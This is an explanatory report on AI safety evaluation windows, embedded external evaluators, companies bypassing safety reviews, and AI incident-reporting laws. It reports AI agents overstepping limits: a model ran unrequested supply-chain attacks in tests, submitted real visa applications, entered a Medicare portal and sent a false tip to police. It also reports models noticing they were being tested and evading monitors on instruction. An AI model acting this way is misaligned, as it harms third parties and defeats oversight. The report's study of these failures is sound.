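Access still varied widely in 2026, even for a single model. OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and began to release it on 3 September, so OpenAI had at least 27 days for further tests and new safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version. On two of those days it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo does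 not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the window was so short. By comparison, METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's task horizon.

Irregular, a company that tested the model's hacking skills, instead credits OpenAI in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* for the depth of evaluation it allowed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested Astra before release. The system card gives AISI's results but not how long it had access, though it does give the length of Apollo's access.

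### What a short window loses

Testers have to work to draw out everything a model can do. They give it better instructions, better tools and more computing power, a process called elicitation. AISI has found that raising the usual limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears to be.

Some safety tests need long runs to show what a model can do. AISI spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took just over five hours, but the median was 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every attempt after 12 hours, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures.

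The older GPT-6 Astra also solved the test in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours, so a single attempt would typically take more than half of a three-day window. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution about the break-ins: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do.

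Human analysis takes time too. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, it combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported the flaws as harmless. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it only after release.

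Testers need many runs to detect rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers who see no misbehaviour in *n* runs can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

The table shows how long this takes if the testers can do 100 runs at a time and each run lasts 16 hours, which is close to the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

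| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 3 per cent | 16 hours |
| 500 | above 0.6 per cent | 3.3 days |
| 3,000 | above 0.1 per cent (1 in 1,000) | 20 days |
| 20,000 | above 0.015 per cent | 133 days |

A popular model can do millions of tasks a day, so even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean it misbehaves thousands of times a day.

Running tests in parallel can save much of the time, but it takes money. With 1,000 runs at once, the 3,000 runs would take two days. They would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. A large developer can easily afford that. A small nonprofit may not be able to, and it also needs the developer to let it run the model that often. Shorter tests are much cheaper to repeat. Apollo ran one version of its test 20,000 times in its three days and saw no failures.

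The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use. Repeating one task 3,000 times reveals little about other tasks, and more repeats don't help if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. In Apollo's tests of Astra, 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum contained a mention in the model's reasoning that it might be in a test.

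If the testers find a fault, the company has to fix it and test again. Retraining changes the model, so the earlier clean runs are only weak evidence about the new version, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take another 20 days at the original pace. A company that has announced a launch date will be tempted to add a filter that blocks the bad behaviour instead of retraining the model.

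### Astra and the British results

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the rollout of Astra began, AISI published the results of simulated hacking tests on the model. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install, although nobody had asked it to attack outside software projects. The rate was 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

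The system card of 3 September already described the attacks, so these dates don't show that OpenAI released the model before it knew about them. The card reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI told the model more explicitly not to use the internet, the rate fell to two in 500. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had discussed the findings publicly by 8 September.

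OpenAI therefore had AISI's first results by the day of the release. The published dates don't show when OpenAI received the 29.2 per cent figure or the comparison with older models. The difference between 12 and 29.2 per cent probably comes from the test set-up or the counting method, not from the model getting worse during September.

If the true attack rate under the stricter instructions is two in 500, a tester who did only 100 runs would have had a 67 per cent chance of seeing no attacks.

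OpenAI presented Astra as better aligned than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had good evidence for this. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In another test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, the models could cheat by attacking a server outside their task. Sol did so in 55 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's test, however, Sol did better than Astra. Both rankings can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations, but someone who saw only OpenAI's tests would have had too favourable a view of Astra. The system card's summary of AISI's findings on 3 September gave no figures for Sol.

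AISI was also still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model. Astra had often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI was testing whether it had attacked only because it thought no real person would suffer. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the release didn't depend on the result, because AISI had tested Astra without the classifiers, the software filters meant to block such attacks in the public version. But that answer relies more on the safeguards, and according to the same system card, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

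AISI could not have designed this test much earlier, because it based the simulation on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions that AI agents took against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own evaluations that summer. Tests built from past incidents can find known kinds of failure in new models, but AISI calls detecting new kinds an urgent and open question.

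Some mistakes in the testing were found only after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of medical questions because it had configured the test wrongly. This error probably didn't affect anyone's safety, but one in a more important test could also go unnoticed for 19 days.

The public again saw test results after the release with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published the Zero Energy findings on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, but that does not establish when OpenAI learned the results.

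### Risks that begin before the release

Even a perfect test just before release comes too late to prevent problems during training or internal deployment. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have had a pre-release test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise inside the company before a model is released. A misaligned model could start an unauthorised copy of itself there or tamper with the training of its successor, perhaps months before the public can use it. The danger also depends on the company. If two developers used identical models, the one whose monitors missed some of its computers would run a greater risk. Outsiders who receive only a finished model can't test for such gaps in monitoring.

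One alternative is to examine the whole company at regular intervals, which is the approach METR took in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. The developers could decide which non-public information METR published. The report came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after the period it covers, so it was better suited to finding lasting weaknesses than to stopping a particular training run.

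Since the breach, OpenAI has required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and has restricted their use for a period afterward. Testing at this stage is useful because much of the risk begins when staff start using a model. But it also gives OpenAI a new reason to hurry the tests, because its researchers can't work with their best model until the tests are over.

### Evaluators inside the company

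An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI.

Embedding evaluators at the developer could relieve much of the time pressure before a release. Evaluators who have followed a model since early in its training already have their tools working and know where to look for problems, so they can use the last few days to check the final version. They can also examine models that will never be released.

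Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

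Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. METR, a nonprofit, comes closer to meeting that standard.

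OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could work against their developers in secret, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
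- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators can see source code, training data and monitoring systems when a task requires it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee can follow up something odd in a neighbouring project, while an evaluator with access for one task may have to ask first. If OpenAI had agreed in June to an outside study of its chatbot's honesty, the evaluators would have had no reason to look at the package service that its agents were using as a message board.

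Both companies have also argued with evaluators about publication. Two people told Reuters that, until at least 5 October, the companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express). Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve whole reports. The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator might carry secrets to a competitor. But a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk, as the redactions in METR's report on faster research at Anthropic showed.

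Evaluators also need staff to talk to them freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If staff stay silent, an evaluator with full access to documents could still miss a problem that nobody had written down.

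The teams are also small. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Apollo's team at OpenAI also has six members and will stay for four months. Teams of this size could still do useful work if they thoroughly checked a few important claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends a version of this, in which the developer states why it believes its models are safe and the evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim.

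It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. None of the reported terms lets an evaluator delay a release or requires the company to answer a warning by a certain date. Publishing findings puts pressure on a company but usually takes weeks or months. In an emergency, evaluators would have to persuade the same managers who can overrule the company's staff, unless the evaluators' contracts let them go directly to the board's safety committee.

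## What happens when a safety review is bypassed?

An organisation bypasses a safety review when it goes ahead without one that its own rules or the law require. This saves the time the review would have taken, but the organisation doesn't learn whatever the reviewers would have found. An evaluator or safety committee can only influence decisions that reach it.

### What counts as a bypass

From outside, a bypass is easy to confuse with other things a company might do.

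| What the company does | Does a review come first? | Is it a bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a required review | No | Yes |
| Says the requirement doesn't apply | No, or only a lighter one | Only if the requirement does apply |
| Gets approval after the launch | No | Yes, even if the reviewers approve |
| Publishes the safety evidence late | Perhaps | Not of the review itself, though it may break a promise to publish |
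| Lawfully changes the rule, then launches | Only what the new rule requires | No |
| Uses an authorised emergency exception | Often not until afterwards | No |

Approval after launch is the easiest kind of bypass to mistake for a proper review, because the file still contains an approval. But reviewers who object at that point have to ask for the product to be recalled instead of delayed, which is much harder.

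Changing a safety rule can weaken safety as much as ignoring it, but critics can see the new rule and object, as they did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. However, they may see it too late. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that under SB 53, large developers have 30 days to report major changes to their frameworks. A company could apparently change a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public almost a month later.

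An emergency exception is part of the rules. The people who write the rules decide in advance who may use it, when, and what that person must report afterwards. Operators of US nuclear plants, for example, may depart from their licence conditions when they must act at once to protect the public, because waiting for a review would increase the danger. In the AI cases below, the companies wanted to test or launch a product, and they would mainly have lost time and money by waiting.

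### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them. In November 2022, four months before the release of GPT-4, Microsoft was testing a new chatbot for its Bing search engine on the public in India. Users complained about its behaviour, but hardly anyone else noticed until the following February, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. By then Microsoft had publicly announced the chatbot, and it was behaving strangely in long conversations, so Microsoft limited them to five turns.

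The public learned only in June 2024, about 19 months after the complaints, that the safety board might not have approved the Indian test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation in the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 without prior review by the board.

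OpenAI's directors found out sooner. An employee told one of them as they left a long board meeting, according to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. Windows Central reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had been at the meeting and had not mentioned the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Neither company is known to have disciplined anyone.

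*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi giving the company's general argument for testing products on the public: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He was right that real users find faults that testers miss, but a public test helps only if someone with authority over the launch reads the complaints. The users in India had found faults in the chatbot, and it still had similar ones when Microsoft launched it about three months later.

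Two other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the safety board's approval. Hagey reports that in late 2022 he assured OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made the other allegation under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review,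 according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's testimony is evidence about what Altman told her, but it does not establish that the model missed its review.

Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee also said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI's lawyers rejected Musk's allegations, and the jury sided with the company (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whose account of the safety reviews is correct.

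Only the safety board should be able to grant an exemption from its own review, and it should do so in writing. If Murati's account is right, this rule would have helped, because nobody would have had to rely on an executive to report what the lawyers had said.

### Late and missing safety reports

A model card or system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies voluntarily promised to publish these reports for every major release more powerful than the existing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and others made a voluntary promise to publicly report their models' capabilities and be open about their risk assessments.

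Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune's reporters had asked about the missing card by 2 April, and Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports in a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google added a mention of outside testers to the card 12 days later but did not name them.

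The card was six pages long, and a longer report appeared in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The company replied that it was meeting its commitments and that testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But by Google's own account, the institute received the model only after the public did, so its tests could not have informed the decision to release.

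Google had called the first version a "preview" and promised more detail with the final one. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Otherwise, a company could delay its safety report for months by continuing to call the model a "preview". That spring, OpenAI also published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That may have been a fair reading of OpenAI's promises, but OpenAI itself decided what they covered.

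xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. It did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Futurism quotes his view that Google and OpenAI, for all their faults, at least did some safety testing before release and documented it. The known facts support a narrower complaint, that xAI had published nothing to show what it had tested.

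xAI published its first model card in August, about six weeks after the release, together with a new safety framework. The framework set a limit for releasing a model: it had to lie in less than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose own card gave a rate of 71.9 per cent. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company did not directly acknowledge breaking its rule.

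xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. This is a reasonable argument for having a separate limit for coding models. xAI could have written one into the framework before the release. It is also not obvious that dishonesty matters less in a coding model, which can run software and report on its own work.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

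Some of these promises became law in California when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before deploying it, and must follow its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)).

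OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

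OpenAI denied this. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its Safety Advisory Group had agreed that this model lacked such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model.

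So OpenAI does not appear to have skipped the review. The disagreement is over whether the reviewers applied the right rule and had enough evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

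The timing of the clarification is hard to defend even if OpenAI's reading is correct. The company could legally have amended the framework before the release. Instead, it explained the rule in the same document that announced the result, which made it difficult for outsiders to tell a clarification from an exemption.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known. The Midas Project can't take the case to court itself because the law doesn't let private parties sue for this kind of violation.

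The dispute also shows that the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague framework than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the decisions California still has to make. Companies would gain less from vagueness if they had to publish their interpretation of a threshold before testing a model against it.

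### Why one bypass can lead to another

The longer a review takes, the more it costs a company to wait for it. Suppose delaying a launch by a month would cost $3 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so going ahead would be $2 million cheaper even if the company were certain to pay the full penalty. A developer counts as large under the law once its annual revenue passes $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Several violations could bring a larger bill, and a scandal might cost far more than the fine.

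An unpunished violation lowers the fine managers should expect for the next one. Managers might think it equally likely that the attorney general punishes half of all violations or only one in 20, which puts the chance of punishment at 27.5 per cent. After one violation without a penalty, they should lower that estimate to about 21 per cent, and after three, to about 11 per cent. For a violation that carries a $1 million fine, the expected fine would fall from $275,000 to about $107,000 after three unpunished violations. Managers at other companies can draw the same conclusion without breaking any rule themselves.

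There is some evidence that competition increased the pressure on companies not to wait. A New York Times report, which Communications Today reprinted, found that Microsoft and Google became more willing to take risks with their own ethical guidelines after ChatGPT's success. The report drew on 15 current and former employees and on internal documents. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things they could fix later.

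That doesn't show that slow reviews caused the bypasses. Nobody has published how long the Deployment Safety Board would have taken to review the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo. Slow review doesn't explain the late Gemini card well, because Google said it had finished its tests before the release, and six pages should not take three weeks to write. Low priority or reluctance to disclose seems more likely. In the Codex case, the main obstacle may have been building the safeguards rather than waiting for a committee.

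The evidence that one bypass leads to another is also mixed. In early 2025, OpenAI published a card for its Deep Research product weeks late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March, OpenAI decided in April not to publish one for GPT-4.1, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. We would expect this sequence if each company had noticed that the others went unpunished. But the companies all faced the same competitive pressure, and the new US administration had made clear that it wanted lighter regulation, so the lapses could have happened independently.

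xAI later moved in the opposite direction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity. SB 53 can explain why the company publishes cards now, but not why it started in August 2025, before the law took effect. Public criticism may have helped, as may the European duties that began to apply that month. Customers can also impose a cost. Microsoft gave Grok 4 only a limited preview on its cloud service instead of a full launch, according to Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model*, though the article links this to Grok's earlier offensive output and not to the missing card.

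The chance of punishment also depends on whether anyone finds out. Journalists were asking Google about its missing card within eight days, and the Midas Project objected to the Codex release within five. Both could see the problem from public documents. The missing approval for the Indian test became public only after 19 months, when a former employee revealed it. Other internal bypasses may well have gone unreported, which would make the known cases a poor guide to how often reviews are skipped or what usually follows.

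Bypassing a safety review leaves a gap in the evidence even when no harm follows. After its release, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Because xAI had published no test results, outsiders couldn't tell whether its testers had missed this behaviour, which would call for better tests, or had seen it and accepted it, which would call for a stricter release decision. Later reviewers also need earlier results for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute could show that Astra attacked outside software more often than its predecessor only because it had figures for both models.

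A review can leave the same gap if the company runs the tests but doesn't monitor them properly. In September 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* reported on emails in which OpenAI staff worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. This would be a bypass only if a rule required the monitoring. Either way, a committee that later asked what a model had done in those tests would have an incomplete record.

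## What must AI developers tell governments, and how soon?

A government usually learns of a safety problem inside an AI company only when the company reports it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report the most serious problems to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, and bills in Congress would require reporting nationwide. Nearly all reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the problem, so they can reduce the time it takes to escalate a problem but not the time it takes to detect one.

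### The duties compared

The state entries below are based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of that state's law.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
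| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
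| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from having good reason to believe that one occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as New York | 1 January 2027 |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Any suitable authority, such as the police | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act: notice of a model | Model meets, or will meet, the test for "systemic risk" | Two weeks | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
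| EU AI Act: incidents | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same as above | Same as above; the code is voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation, by one summary | Bill only |
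| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | None stated | Demand made in October 2026 |

The state fines for failing to report apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must still report, but it does not face these fines. This could include a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet.

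The EU's AI Act can require developers to notify the regulator about a model before anything has gone wrong. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Once a developer knows a model will exceed the EU threshold, it has two weeks to tell the Commission, which may be while training is still under way.

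The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Signing the code is voluntary and is a way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

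Every three months, large developers must also send California and New York a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. In California a company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

Illinois passed its law unusually fast. The bill dated from January 2025, but its first Senate amendment was filed on 11 May 2026, and the House passed the amended bill 110 to 0 on 27 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, 56 days after that amendment was filed (National Law Review, 2026). The legislature probably saved time by copying from other states; Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template in all three states.

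Congress has been slower. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. In July, the bill was with a House committee.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier proposal allowed 15 days for incident reports and the new bill allows 72 hours.

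### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. Any one of these events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
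- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the rule about deception can apply before serious harm has occurred. If a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The EU's code gives a company five days to report the same theft. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover unauthorised access to weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. Three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act require no harm.

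The narrow state definition keeps the number of reports low, so an agency with a small staff can read each one properly. But it may also leave a state with no report of the failures that come before a disaster.

### Three incidents involving public agencies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents interfered with three public services. One agent entered the portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other two, which both involved Anthropic's models.

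| What the agent did | When | When the developer found out | When the authorities were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got into a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Filed 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | By about the end of September | About the end of September |

The visa applications came from an ordinary test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

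Probably none of these cases would count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The false tip deceived the police, but the definition covers only deception of the developer. Entering the Medicare portal without permission comes closest to a cyberattack, which the laws list among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but it did nothing like $1 billion of damage. If all three laws had been in force, the companies could therefore have complied without reporting anything.

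Suppose a wider definition had covered all three. The government learned of the Medicare access after 84 days. The developer took 44 to 74 of those days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay by 7 to 37 days. California's 15-day deadline would have cut it by at most 25 days, and not at all if the developer made the discovery in the last few days of August.

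A reporting deadline would have helped less in Philadelphia, because nearly all of the delay was in detection. Anthropic took at least nine weeks to notice the tip, then told the police within about two weeks. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Four to five months passed between the first visa applications and the disclosure. If Anthropic had noticed the first applications within a few weeks, it could probably have prevented the August ones.

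### When the clock starts

The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. Under California's law, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a company could argue that they don't begin until it has investigated and concluded that the event meets the definition. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

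OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, so a 15-day deadline would have changed nothing. But its staff already knew on 27 June that agents were using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. If that was enough to form a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in.

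It is doubtful that this condition was met, because nobody had been hurt and the deception rule might not have applied. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts, since the state laws refer to what "the frontier developer" learns without specifying whether one engineer's knowledge is enough.

Under US rules on breaches of medical data, an organisation counts as having discovered a breach on the first day that any member of its staff knew about it, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to monitor their agents, since poor monitoring would no longer postpone the reporting deadline. It would also press managers to make sure warnings reach them. It would be hard to decide what diligence is reasonable when a company runs thousands of agents at once and some of them have been instructed to hack.

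Even a 72-hour deadline is too long for a government to help contain an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents gained high-level access within 13 hours. A report after three days is more useful for warning other possible victims and preventing a repeat.

Early reports will also contain mistakes. On 17 July, OpenAI still thought it might be a victim of the breach. All three state laws let a developer correct its report later, which makes a short deadline easier to accept.

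### The demand for immediate disclosure

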